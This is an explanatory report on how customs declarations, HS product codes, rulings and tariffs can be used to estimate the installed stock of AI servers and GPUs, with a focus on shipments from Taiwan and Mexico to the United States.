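# Customs and trade statistics on AI servers and GPUs as evidence of installed stock

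## What customs records measure and how an accelerator crosses borders

Customs statistics record the goods that enter and leave a country. Government agencies compile them from the declarations that importers and exporters file for each shipment. Economists now use them to track trade in AI accelerators and AI servers. Accelerators, such as Nvidia's data-center graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), are the chips on which companies train and run AI models. AI servers are the computers that contain these chips.

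Many users of trade figures ultimately want to know the installed stock, meaning the number of accelerators physically in place in a country on a given date. No public register records it. Trade data are useful because most accelerators cross at least one border before they are switched on, and because the figures are official, monthly and independent of what vendors choose to disclose. Vendors' own geographic breakdowns are of limited help. NVIDIA's *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts, sorts revenue by the location of customers' headquarters. The company estimates that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data center revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers was attributable to end customers based in the United States and Europe, and even those customers may install the machines elsewhere.

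### From wafer to data center

One example is an Nvidia Blackwell GPU that ends up in a data center in Texas. Nvidia designs the chip and pays other companies to make it. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) produces silicon wafers, each holding many copies of the chip, called dies. Advanced packaging then joins several pieces into one working accelerator. According to I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, a top-end Blackwell GPU contains two large compute dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which TSMC connects with a technology called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). In late 2025 all of TSMC's CoWoS plants were in Taiwan. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as memory suppliers, so parts of the accelerator may cross a border before it is assembled.

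Contract manufacturers then mount the packaged GPUs on boards with general-purpose processors (CPUs), fit the boards into a removable server unit called a compute tray, and slide the trays into a rack. A U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruling letter, *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), describes the last stages in unusual detail for a GB300 NVL72 rack that a Texas subsidiary of the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron wanted to import. The rack holds 18 compute trays, each with two CPUs and four GPUs, for a total of 72 GPUs. The trays come from Taiwan to Mexico, where workers install them in the rack with a cooling manifold, add the power module and network switch, run the cables, test the rack, and pack it for shipment to the United States.

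| Leg | What crosses the border | Declarations it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea to Taiwan | Memory stacks | Korean export, Taiwanese import |
| Taiwan to Mexico | Compute trays | Taiwanese export, Mexican import |
| Mexico to the United States | Complete rack | Mexican export, US import |

On this route the finished GPUs cross two borders and generate up to four customs declarations. Adding up all countries' imports counts them twice, once on arrival in Mexico and again in the United States. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, by Federal Reserve Board economists de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), puts world trade in servers, graphics cards and related parts at more than $272 billion in the first half of 2025, 65% above a year earlier. A total like this can count the same GPU both as part of a tray and as part of a rack.

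Many servers ship directly from Taiwan to the United States without passing through Mexico. Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga write in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) that server assembly is much harder to trace than chip design or fabrication, because a server has so many components and its makers work in Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centers.

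Making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona adds a border crossing, because the silicon goes to Taiwan for packaging and returns to the United States inside a finished GPU. TechNews' *輝達首批美國生產 GB300 晶片台積電 Fab 21 下線，但還要運回台灣封裝* (2026) reported that TSMC's Arizona factory had produced its first GB300 chips but that they still had to be packaged in Taiwan. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) reported in July that this was true of every Blackwell die from Arizona. The detour may end, because TSMC and the packaging company Amkor have signed a ten-year agreement to expand advanced packaging in Arizona, according to *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (Chen, 2026). However, I-Connect007 expected Amkor's plant there to open only in 2027 or 2028.

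Assembly is also moving to the United States. In July 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Wistron opened a $700 million plant in Fort Worth, Texas, which was already mass-producing GB300 "superchips", boards that combine CPUs and GPUs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia supplier Wistron opens $700m Texas factory to build Grace Blackwell superchips*). It was the first US mass-production plant among Nvidia's contract manufacturers, according to Lee (2026, *Wistron opens first US mass-production plant*). The server maker Wiwynn followed in September with a factory in Socorro, Texas (Yu, 2026, *Wiwynn deepens US AI server footprint with US$1.6 billion Texas manufacturing hub*). A GPU packaged abroad and sent to a board factory in Texas enters the country as a component, so the import figures show a smaller value, and probably a different product code, than if it had arrived in a complete rack.

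### What a declaration contains

A customs declaration lists a product code, a value, a quantity, often a weight, and the countries involved. American importers file theirs electronically with customs, and exporters file through a parallel system. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Guide to the U.S. International Trade Statistical Program* is the main description of how these filings become statistics. The Bureau tabulates all the documents that customs collects, so the figures have no sampling error. It counts physical movement whether or not a sale takes place, so servers that a cloud company ships to its own data center abroad count as exports, although no vendor would book any revenue.

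Quantity and weight are weaker evidence than value. The unit of quantity depends on the product code, and one "unit" of computer equipment can be a tray or a complete rack. The U.S. Census Bureau publishes shipping weights only for sea and air freight, so there is none for a rack trucked in from Mexico. It can also withhold quantity or weight when the figures would expose one company's shipments, which could happen in a trade with so few large manufacturers. The Bureau writes that most reporting errors involve missing or invalid product codes, quantities, weights and states of origin. These errors hardly affect total imports but can distort the figures for detailed products, which are the figures needed to identify AI servers.

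The country listed for an import is also easy to misread. The country of shipment is where the goods were sent from, while the country of origin is where they were made for legal purposes. A later stop changes the origin only if work done there substantially transforms the product. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *International Trade Definitions*, the Bureau publishes imports by country of origin and none by country of shipment, and it uses the country of shipment as the origin only when the origin can't be determined.

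The origin of Pegatron's rack depends on the legal purpose. U.S. Customs and Border Protection reasoned that the compute trays give the rack its character and that the work done in Mexico does not turn them into a new article, so for trade-remedy duties the rack comes from Taiwan. But the agency also found that the rack qualifies for preferential treatment under the trade agreement among the United States, Mexico and Canada, which deems digital processing units shipped from a member country to originate there.

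The American export declaration names the country where the buyer will use or further process the goods, as far as the shipper knows at the time of export. If the shipper does not know, the export is recorded under the last country to which the shipper knows the goods will go in the same form. A server sold to a distributor in Singapore can therefore remain recorded as a Singaporean import even if it later goes elsewhere.

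### Product codes

Nearly every customs authority classifies goods with the Harmonized System (HS), which the World Customs Organization maintains. The system has more than 5,000 product groups, each with a six-digit code. More than 200 countries and economies use it, and it covers over 98% of world merchandise trade, according to the World Customs Organization's *What is the Harmonized System (HS)?*. The European Commission's *Harmonised System* explains that the first two digits identify the chapter, the first four the heading, and all six the subheading. Countries then add their own digits.

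In 8471.50.0150, the code for Pegatron's rack, 84 is the chapter for machinery, 8471 is the heading for computers, and 8471.50 is the subheading for processing units. Mexico and Taiwan use the same first six digits. The United States adds the last four to form the ten-digit HTS code it uses for imports. It classifies exports under a separate ten-digit list, Schedule B, which has about 10,000 categories compared with about 20,000 for imports, so a product's import and export codes may differ after the sixth digit.

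An interagency committee decides on the ten-digit statistical categories. Under the rules in USITC's *484(f) Committee*, a new category should typically have $1 million in annual trade and needs at least three importers or exporters reporting in an average month, so that nobody can work out one firm's business. Accelerators easily meet the trade threshold, but a category narrow enough to isolate one maker's product could have too few reporting firms, regardless of its trade value.

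Most international trade data classify goods only to the six-digit level of the Harmonized System (HS). De Soyres and colleagues point out that AI hardware shares its codes at that level with ordinary computers and parts. The World Customs Organization revises the HS only every five or six years, which is slow for this industry.

### Two ways of valuing a shipment

The customs value of a US import is generally the price the buyer paid or will pay, excluding import duty, international freight and insurance. The c.i.f. value (cost, insurance and freight) includes freight, insurance and similar charges but still excludes duty. A hypothetical rack that sells for $3,000,000 and costs $30,000 to fly in and insure has a customs value of $3,000,000 and a c.i.f. value of $3,030,000.

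The Census Bureau publishes US import values both with and without freight and insurance. Many other countries, including Taiwan, include these charges in import values but not in export values. The importer's figure can therefore exceed the exporter's for the same rack even when both filed correctly. The United States values its exports differently, at the price plus the cost of getting the goods to the port of departure.

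None of these values is the price of an accelerator. A rack's value includes its cooling, power and networking equipment and the assembler's margin. The buyer and seller may also belong to the same corporate group. The U.S. Census Bureau states that this relationship should not influence the customs value, but an outsider cannot check whether it did. If the buyer supplied the foreign factory with tools, designs or engineering work, the importer must include their value in the declaration. The Bureau subtracts that amount if the importer reports it separately; otherwise it stays in and inflates the value per unit.

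### Arrivals, clearances and re-exports

American import figures come in two versions. General imports count all physical arrivals, including goods that enter a bonded warehouse or a Foreign Trade Zone, an enclosed area under customs supervision where companies can store or manufacture goods before paying duty. Imports for consumption count goods that have cleared customs, either on arrival or when they leave the warehouse or zone. A server that enters a zone in March and leaves for a data center in May is a general import in March and an import for consumption in May. If the owner ships it abroad from the zone instead, it never becomes an import for consumption. General imports are therefore the better guide to when hardware reached the country, while imports for consumption better show when it became free to use there.

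Exports are also divided into domestic exports and re-exports. Domestic exports are goods produced in the United States, plus foreign goods altered or made more valuable there. Re-exports are foreign goods that leave in substantially the same condition as they arrived. In February 2026, for example, the US government granted a license for Nvidia to sell small amounts of the H200, an older accelerator, to China, on condition that the chips first pass an inspection in the United States, where they incur a 25% import tariff. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* states that the program had not yet produced any revenue. Any chip sold this way would count as a US import and then as a US re-export without running in an American data center.

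Re-export figures miss some of the imported GPUs that leave the United States. If a factory in Texas builds imported GPUs into a server and sells it to a customer in Europe, the server counts as a domestic export because the GPUs are no longer in the condition in which they arrived. Goods that only pass through the country under customs bond should be left out of the trade figures, but many companies file an ordinary import entry for them and later an export declaration. This doesn't change the overall trade balance, but it distorts the figures for trade with individual countries.

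### Who publishes the figures

The U.S. Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis issue a joint monthly release, the FT-900, normally about five weeks after the month ends. Data by ten-digit product code and partner country are available through the USA Trade Online website and an API. Each June the Census Bureau revises the previous three years of data, moving late filings into the month where they belong. It also publishes imports by six-digit product code and state of destination, but warns that the state listed may only be the location of a storage or distribution point.

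Taiwan's Ministry of Finance publishes faster, releasing preliminary totals for broad product groups and main trading partners within about the first ten days of the following month. These totals are one of the earliest regular signs of how many servers are on their way. Taiwan's International Trade Administration runs a database with more detailed national codes.

UN Comtrade, the United Nations' trade database, gathers national figures at the six-digit level. It is the usual source for comparing many countries, but also the slowest, because each country has to report first. It lists trade by Taiwan, the most important exporter of AI servers, under "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified", which is easy to overlook. The monthly series in de Soyres and colleagues' February 2026 study, which drew on Comtrade and national sources, ended in July 2025.

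### Flows and stocks

All of these series measure flows, the goods that crossed a border during a month or a year, while installed stock is the quantity in place on a given date. If a country imports 100,000 accelerators one year and 60,000 the next, the flow has dropped by 40% while the stock may have grown to 160,000. Estimating the stock requires adding up arrivals over several years and subtracting what left again or went out of service. The import date can also be earlier than the installation date, because the official month of import is the month customs released the goods, and the machines may then sit in a warehouse until a building has power.

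Customs records omit goods made and installed in the same country. A server that a Taiwanese factory sells to a Taiwanese data center leaves no trade record, and neither does a Huawei accelerator built and used in China, except for any imported parts. Import data have worked comparatively well for the United States because nearly all of its accelerators have come from abroad. Once companies can package Arizona-made chips in Arizona and build them into servers in Texas, some accelerators will reach American data centers with little besides their memory counted as imports. US imports could then level off while the installed stock kept growing as fast as before.

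## Which product codes AI servers and GPUs are declared under

Traders declare AI servers and their boards mostly under three six-digit codes for computers and computer parts, and loose GPU chips under a fourth code, for processors. All four codes also cover ordinary goods unrelated to AI.

| Code | What it covers | AI hardware | Ordinary goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | Nvidia DGX servers, compute trays, complete racks | Web servers, desktop towers shipped without a keyboard and screen |
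| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Nvidia HGX baseboards | Add-on units for ordinary computers |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Boards with GPUs on them, server chassis | Gaming cards, laptop motherboards |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Loose GPUs | Processors for phones, cars and PCs |

The DGX and HGX examples come from de Soyres and colleagues. A DGX is a complete AI server sold by Nvidia. An HGX baseboard is the board inside it that holds the GPUs and the links between them. On this reading, the same GPUs fall under 8471.80 if the board crosses the border alone and under 8471.50 if it crosses inside a server.

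### Computer, unit or part

Customs officers classify an article by what it is when it arrives, using tests in the legal notes to the tariff schedule. In the American schedule, the notes on computers are in the U.S. International Trade Commission (USITC)'s *Nuclear Reactors, Boilers, Machinery and Mechanical Appliances; Parts Thereof*. These notes require a computer, or "automatic data processing machine", to be able to store its programs and the data they immediately need, let the user program it freely, perform the arithmetic the user specifies, and run a program without human intervention, including any logical decisions along the way.

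A separate piece of equipment counts as a unit of a computer if it is used only or mainly with computers, connects to the central processor directly or through other units, and exchanges data in a form the system can use. The notes do not require a unit to work on its own.

Code 8471.50 covers "processing units other than those of subheading 8471.41 or 8471.49". Those two subheadings are for computers that come with input and output devices, such as a keyboard and a screen. A data-center server has neither, so it falls under 8471.50 whether or not it contains accelerators. Code 8471.80 covers units that have no code of their own. Code 8473.30 covers parts and accessories "suitable for use solely or principally with" computers, which can include a bare chassis or a board carrying a data-center GPU.

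A computer part that has its own heading in the machinery and electronics chapters falls under that heading, even if it is useful only in a computer. A loose GPU is an integrated circuit, so it falls under heading 8542. Once the GPU is soldered to a board with memory and power circuits, the board is classified as a computer part or a computer unit instead.

The notes also exclude networking equipment from heading 8471 when it arrives separately, so a network switch shipped on its own is outside the three server codes. The same switch inside a finished rack adds to the rack's value under 8471.50. If manufacturers start shipping switches inside complete racks instead of separately, the recorded server trade rises without any additional accelerators.

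In American import data, most of the value is under 8471.50. Base's *HTS 8471.50.01*, a page on a website that compiles customs data, puts US imports under that code at about $20.3 billion in January 2026. Base's *HTS 8471.80* puts imports of the other units at about $1.7 billion. Both pages attribute all the imports to a single country, which cannot be right, so these totals are only a rough guide.

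### The code for GPU chips

The United States has a tariff code for GPUs, 8542.31.0040. It falls under the international six-digit code 8542.31, which covers every kind of processor. The text of 8542.31 in the WCO's *Harmonized System* begins with "processors and controllers, whether or not combined with memories", so memory stacks in the same package do not by themselves exclude a GPU. The American schedule divides 8542.31 into 13 ten-digit lines, according to Tandom's tariff lookup page *Processors and controllers, whether or not combined with memories, converters*. Besides the GPU line, these include lines for 8-bit, 16-bit and 32-bit devices and one for digital signal processors.

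De Soyres and colleagues found that US imports under that line were far below what TSMC's production of Nvidia chips would imply. They suggest a plausible explanation, which is that GPUs usually leave Asia inside graphics cards or servers.

The classification rules strongly support that explanation. TSMC packages GPUs in Taiwan, and if a Taiwanese manufacturer mounts one on a board there, the chip is not exported separately. The board then goes into a compute tray, and the exporter declares the tray. A company importing a GB300 rack into Texas correctly declares the rack and its 72 GPUs as one article under 8471.50, so the GPUs add nothing to 8542.31.0040, a code for integrated circuits.

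The code for graphics processing units may also miss smaller numbers of chips. An importer might declare loose accelerators under one of the other processor codes, and Google's TPUs, which are not graphics processing units, probably belong under another code even when they are shipped as chips.

Imports under the GPU code should rise as American board factories open. When Wistron's plant in Fort Worth imports packaged GPUs to mount on its boards, 8542.31.0040 is the natural code for them. A jump in imports under that code could therefore mean that assembly had moved to Texas, with no change in the number of GPUs reaching the country. The United States has a matching export code, and Base's *Schedule B 8542.31.00.40* gives its unit as the number of pieces. Exporters of loose GPUs therefore report a count of chips, but that count excludes GPUs exported inside servers.

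### The ruling on the GB300 rack

Companies that are unsure which code to declare a product under can ask U.S. Customs and Border Protection for a ruling before they import it. These rulings are public, and they are better evidence of which products a code covers than lists of example products, because in each ruling the agency applies the law to a particular machine.

The most informative letter for AI servers is N359764, which covers Pegatron's GB300 NVL72 rack. On March 16, 2026, a customs broker asked where the rack originates and whether it qualifies under the trade agreement among the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA). U.S. Customs and Border Protection replied on March 31. The broker had not asked about the product code, but the agency needed it to apply the agreement and accepted the broker's proposal of 8471.50.0150. The official description of that line ends in "Other". It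 is a residual category, so the rack, one of the most powerful computers on sale, shares the code with much less powerful processing units.

The compute trays also fall under 8471.50 when they enter Mexico from Taiwan, so a four-GPU tray and a 72-GPU rack are both legally classified as processing units.

The agency found that the rack originates in Taiwan for trade-remedy duties, even though it is assembled in Mexico. It applied the substantial transformation test, which is whether the work done in a country produces an article with a new name, character or use. The rack also contains components from China and Vietnam, but the agency considered the Taiwanese trays decisive because they do the essential processing.

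The rack qualifies under the USMCA only through the agreement's special provision for digital processing units. It appeared to fail the ordinary criteria because such rules often require imported materials to change classification during production, and the foreign trays have the same six-digit code as the finished rack. The agency applied the special provision because the CPUs and GPUs in the trays perform parallel processing for machine learning, which makes both the trays and the rack digital processing units.

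The ordinary US duty on the code is zero, and the agency did not rule on which additional tariffs might apply or say which country should appear in the trade statistics. If the importer also reports Taiwan in the statistics, a rack trucked in from Mexico is counted as an import from Taiwan.

The letter covers only the facts that Pegatron's broker described. A factory in Mexico that started with loose GPUs and built the trays itself would have a much better case for Mexican origin.

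### Empty chassis, external GPUs and mining boards

Some AI hardware enters the country without its accelerators. SambaNova, an American company that designs its own AI processors, planned to import from China a rack-mounted machine that connects to a server and speeds up AI calculations. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022) describes the imported product as a chassis with circuit boards, power supplies, fans and empty memory sockets. SambaNova would install the two processors, the memory, the firmware and the interface cards after importation.

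The agency wrote that a working machine would meet the conditions for a computer unit, but this one could not operate, so the agency classified it as a computer part. SambaNova's representative had suggested 8473.30.1180, the US line for certain printed circuit assemblies. The agency chose 8473.30.5100, a line for other computer parts, because a full chassis is more than a circuit board. Both lines share the same first six digits, so the choice makes no difference in international data. The trade value recorded under the three server codes includes these chassis, even though none of them contains an accelerator.

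U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025) classifies the AORUS RTX 5090 AI Box under 8473.30.5100, the same ten-digit code as SambaNova's empty chassis. The box plugs into a desktop or laptop for games, 3D modeling or generating images with AI, and also works as a docking station. The code therefore does not distinguish a finished consumer product with a powerful GPU from an empty chassis.

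The two letters are hard to reconcile. The agency thought that a working SambaNova machine, which takes data from a host computer and processes it, would satisfy the test for a unit. The AORUS box appears to do much the same for a laptop, yet the agency called it a part or accessory and explained this only by quoting the code's description. An importer could reasonably have declared the box under 8471.80.

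In *Atlas Power LLC v. United States* (2026), a case in the U.S. Court of International Trade, the government went further and wanted to classify the product outside the three server codes. In late 2021 Atlas Power, a cryptocurrency miner, imported Nvidia CMP 170HX boards from China. Each board carried a GA100, the chip design Nvidia also used in its A100 data-center accelerator. Nvidia had disabled the graphics functions and left out the display output.

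Customs had accepted the boards as computer parts under 8473.30.1180. In court, government lawyers argued for 8543.90.68, a residual code for parts of electrical machines. They said Atlas's servers were not legally computers, because a custom operating system restricted them to mining and the user could not program them freely.

The government's own expert undermined this argument by testifying that Atlas could replace the operating system and that the boards did not stop a machine from running a spreadsheet. Judge Lisa Wang found that the servers were computers. The boards did nothing until someone connected them to a computer, so she found that they were parts of computers. She also found that their principal use was with computers, and the original code therefore stood.

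Atlas still had to pay the 25% tariff on Chinese goods. It had claimed exemptions for boards that render images or improve a computer's graphics performance. One exemption included the term "accelerator modules", but the judge read that term in the context of the full sentence and held that a board with its graphics disabled did not qualify. She also rejected a claim that the boards were unfinished logic boards.

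### Disagreement and error

In the Atlas case, one government defended two codes for the same board, though nobody had misdescribed the product. People can honestly disagree about a code even when the facts are clear, because the legal categories overlap, most of all 8471.80 (units) and 8473.30 (parts). The judge treated a mining board as a part because it could not function independently, although the notes set no such condition for a unit. One could reasonably argue that a GPU board belongs in either code.

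An error is different, because the filer would correct it after seeing the product or the rules. The word "GPU" can cause errors. In the Atlas case, both sides used it sometimes for the chip and sometimes for the whole board, and the judge had to specify which she meant. A clerk who sees "GPU" on an invoice for finished boards might enter the code for chips.

A manufacturer that has settled on a defensible code will probably use it every month, so the growth rate of its trade under that code remains informative even if analysts expect the goods under another. A new ruling can then move the whole flow at once, making one series appear to collapse and another appear to surge. Clerical errors are more scattered, although one valuable misfiled shipment can dominate a month in a small category.

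Adding up the three server codes removes discrepancies in how countries divide trade among them. In July 2025, American and Taiwanese records showed about the same combined trade, roughly $13 billion, although de Soyres and colleagues found that the two countries divided it differently among the codes. The sum misses goods declared under 8542.31 or 8543.90, and it does not correct for importers who deliberately declare a false code.

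### Three definitions of AI trade

Analysts who want a total for AI trade have to decide how many codes to include, and their answers differ enormously.

| Definition | Products included | Share of trade |
|---|---|---|
| de Soyres and colleagues | Three six-digit codes | About 2% of world merchandise trade in 2025 |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) | Roughly 100 product lines | About 15% of world merchandise trade in the first half of 2025 |
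| Waugh | 645 ten-digit US codes | 23% of US imports in 2025 |

The last figure has a different denominator because it covers only the United States, which is buying far more AI hardware than most countries. The gap between 15% and 23% therefore does not show that the American definition is broader. The two world figures are more comparable, and the WTO's is about seven times as large as the other.

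De Soyres and colleagues chose their three codes to stay close to AI computing. They left out 8471.30, which covers laptops, and 8542.31, which covers a mixture of processors. The three codes accounted for about 1% of world trade in 2018. The researchers acknowledge that the measure includes ordinary computer equipment and misses AI products declared under other codes.

The WTO's definition of AI products, from its *Global Trade Outlook* of October 2025, runs from raw silicon and chipmaking machinery to high-end servers. By that measure, AI products accounted for nearly half of the growth in merchandise trade in the first half of 2025. Much of the increase in AI trade came from equipment for making semiconductors, which indicates future chip production but is a poor guide to where accelerators are. A country that imports lithography machines for a new chip factory would record a large increase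 in AI trade even if it installed no AI servers.

In *Trade in AI-Related Products* (2026), Michael Waugh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a language model to select products, aiming to cover everything used to build and run AI infrastructure. According to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026), the work grew out of a question from the bank's president, who wanted to know why trade with Mexico had not fallen despite the tariffs. For that purpose, it made sense to include power equipment and cooling systems along with computers.

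*Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026) describes how Waugh gave the model all 18,364 US import codes and prompted it to compare each one with information from the North American Industry Classification System, which sorts businesses by what they produce. The model rated each code's relevance to AI as high, medium or low and wrote an explanation for each rating. It rated 645 codes as high, about 3.5% of the total.

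Computer hardware makes up about half of the resulting AI trade, and the rest is electrical, networking and cooling equipment and specialty materials, according to Conversable Economist's *How AI Boosts International Trade* (2026). Imports of these AI products grew by 73% between 2023 and 2025, while other imports grew by 3%. The two groups had moved together before 2024, which is some evidence that the products the model selected are connected to the AI boom.

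But the hardware half may account for much of the growth, since its imports more than doubled over roughly the same period. If hardware made up half of the 2025 total and had exactly doubled, the other half would have grown by about 52%, or by less if hardware grew faster. Growth of 52% would still be much more than 3%, so the broader group does seem to contain AI demand, though it is more diluted.

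The dilution comes from treating each code as entirely AI-related or not at all. The group includes refined copper cathodes, whose import value Horwich reports rose by 150% after 2023, but nearly all construction uses copper, not just data centers. Traders also rushed copper into the United States in 2025 because they expected a tariff, so part of the increase may be unrelated to AI. Axios similarly points out that cooling systems go into apartment buildings and office towers as well as data centers. It adds that Waugh does not separate higher prices from larger quantities.

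Waugh got similar results with different prompts and with a coarser matching method that does not use a language model, so the totals do not depend on one wording of the prompt. These checks cannot show that the copper went to data centers, because every version of the method has to accept or reject whole product codes.

The definition also changes which countries look important. Taiwan is the leading source of computing hardware, but Mexico supplies about as much of Waugh's broader group as Taiwan does, a quarter of the total, because it also makes electrical, cooling and networking equipment. Of these definitions, the three server codes are the best starting point for counting accelerators, because they exclude transformers and chipmaking tools but include the trays and racks in which most GPUs are shipped.

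### The chip tariff of January 2026

In January 2026, President Trump imposed a tariff that separates products within the three server codes by computing performance, which the ordinary codes do not do. He imposed it under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on national-security grounds. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) sets a 25% duty on any product under 8471.50, 8471.80 or 8473.30 that is or contains a chip within one of two performance windows.

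| | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|
| First window | More than 14,000 and less than 17,500 | More than 4,500 and less than 5,000 |
| Second window | More than 20,800 and less than 21,100 | More than 5,800 and less than 6,200 |

Total processing performance (TPP) combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

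The factor of 2 reflects that each such operation is a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia rates the H200 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which already counts the two steps separately, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With that TPP and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second, the H200 falls in the first window. JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* identifies the H200 and AMD's MI325X as the chips the windows were meant to cover.

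The windows have upper limits that exclude Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwell GPUs. Loose chips under 8542.31 are also excluded because that code is not on the list.

The tariff has nine special reporting numbers, which importers use in addition to the ordinary product code. Goods subject to the duty go under 9903.79.01. Goods that fall under the three server codes but contain no listed chip go under 9903.79.02. The other seven numbers are for products that contain a listed chip but are exempt because of their intended use. Of these, 9903.79.03 is for US data centers, and the rest are for repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector.

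These declarations are of little use to outsiders, because the January order did not require the government to publish totals by reporting number, and the standard import tables are organized by ordinary product code. In principle, outsiders could learn more from the declarations than from any public trade series, since the importer has to state whether a product contains a certain class of accelerator and what the buyer will do with it.

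Even complete figures would have large gaps. A GB300 rack belongs under 9903.79.02, together with web servers and laptop motherboards. The data-center exemption, 9903.79.03, applies only to facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. Its figures would leave out H200s going to smaller sites and give only a partial value for two aging chip types at large data centers.

Imports in the taxed category, 9903.79.01, might consist largely of accelerators that soon leave the country, because H200s bound for China incur the duty on their way through the United States, while those for large American data centers are exempt. Adding the value of these imports to the American stock would therefore be a mistake. That value could be calculated even if the government published only the revenue, since $25 million in duty implies $100 million of goods.

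The order also required the Secretary of Commerce to report to the president by July 1, 2026 on the market for semiconductors in US data centers. Officials preparing the report could draw on the individual declarations, but the order did not call for the report to be published.

### A separate code for AI servers

A ten-digit statistical code for AI servers would be a simpler way to get public figures, but neither the fall 2025 nor the spring 2026 list of requests to the US committee that creates such codes included one.

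The 484(f) Committee is willing to make fine distinctions. USITC's *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B* includes a July 2026 change that replaces the code for Brussels sprouts, 0704.20.0000, with two codes under the same heading, one for certified organic and one for other. A similar change could divide 8471.50.0150 into processing units with AI accelerators and those without, leaving the international six-digit code unchanged.

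Customs officers already have to apply the chip tariff's definition, which uses a performance formula. A statistical code could use the same formula with a minimum and no maximum, so that it would also cover each new generation of accelerators. US export controls, for example, use a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 as one of their thresholds. Importers would still disagree about some products, but a performance test would separate AI servers from web servers.

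A new US code for AI servers would not help with past data, because nobody could divide the old totals. Taiwan and Mexico would also have to create matching national codes before anyone could follow AI servers along the whole route. A server code would still miss accelerators that arrive as loose chips for assembly in Texas. To count those, the importer would have to use the existing GPU code, or the committee would need to add a line to 8542.31 that also covers TPUs and other accelerators.

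## Server shipments from Taiwan and Mexico to the United States

AI servers reach the United States directly from Taiwan or through factories in Mexico. Analysts therefore track shipments from Taiwan to the United States, from Taiwan to Mexico, and from Mexico to the United States. All three flows have grown several-fold since 2023, but many published figures for them lack a product code.

### From 2023 to mid-2025

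De Soyres and colleagues give the longest series with known codes. It covers the three server codes month by month up to July 2025. Adding up the months gives these totals, in billions of dollars:

| Imports under the three server codes | 2023 | 2024 | January–July 2024 | January–July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, from Taiwan | 24.0 | 47.6 | 25.9 | 59.4 |
| Mexico, from all countries | 13.3 | 19.2 | 10.1 | 20.8 |

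American imports from Taiwan rose from $1.3 billion in January 2023 to $12.9 billion in July 2025. The Mexican row includes parts from every supplier, so it is only a rough guide to the leg from Taiwan. In a quarterly series from the same source, under the same three codes, shipments from Mexico to the United States were 2.7 times as high in the second quarter of 2025 as in the first quarter of 2023.

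The mix of products changed too. In 2023, computer parts (8473.30) made up 57% of US-recorded imports from Taiwan under the three codes. By July 2025, processing units (8471.50), the code for trays and racks, made up 69%. Part of the growth in import value may therefore come from cooling, power equipment and assembly that American factories used to add.

Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs uses a narrower definition of a server, almost certainly code 8471.50 alone. Taiwan News reported the ministry's figure for server exports in the first nine months of 2024 as $15.69 billion, with 78.9% going to the United States. The US share comes to $12.4 billion, the same amount Taiwan recorded in exports to the United States under 8471.50 in those months. Under all three codes, Taiwan recorded $42.2 billion of exports to the United States in the same period, more than three times as much, and a newspaper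 could report either amount as Taiwan's server exports to the United States.

Other reports use much broader product categories. Tom's Hardware's *US imports from Taiwan now exceed imports from China* (2026) cites Taiwanese trade data for chapter 84, which covers machinery from laptops to nuclear reactors. Taiwan's exports to the United States in that chapter rose from $64.2 billion in 2024 to $145.8 billion in 2025. Computers probably account for most of the increase, since nothing else in the chapter was growing as fast, but the total combines servers with other goods, such as machine tools.

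### Taiwan's headline category

The first figure to reach the news each month is the Taiwanese finance ministry's export total for "information, communication and audio-video products". In October 2026 these exports were worth $47.6 billion, up 72.9% from a year earlier, and made up 49.2% of all Taiwan's exports, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan’s October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026).

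Besides servers, the category includes laptops, graphics cards, storage drives, computer parts, network switches and routers, phones, monitors and cameras. It excludes loose GPUs, which the ministry counts with memory and other chips as electronic parts. Exports of electronic parts were worth another $32.7 billion that month. Both categories cover exports to all countries.

Taiwan's exports of all goods to the United States were $32.9 billion in October, or 34% of its total exports. Applying that share to the $47.6 billion gives about $16 billion, which is not a reliable estimate of server shipments to the United States. The 34% share is too low for servers, since the United States bought 78.9% of Taiwan's servers in 2024, but the $47.6 billion is too high a base because the category includes much besides servers. The headline data don't show which error is larger.

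The category total still sets an upper limit on Taiwan's exports of finished servers. But growth in the category does not necessarily mean more machines. The ministry attributed August's record exports partly to higher prices for electronic products, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's August exports hit record high on AI-related demand* (2026).

### The first half of 2026

*Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* (Mexico News Daily, 2026) reports widely quoted figures from the economics department of Banamex, a Mexican bank. In the first half of 2026, Taiwan sold the United States $72.2 billion of AI servers, or 36% of US server imports, and Mexico sold $60.4 billion, or 34.5%. Mexico first overtook Taiwan in May and led for the second quarter as a whole, with nearly 40%. If total US server imports were similar in the two quarters, Mexico's share in the first was about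 29%.

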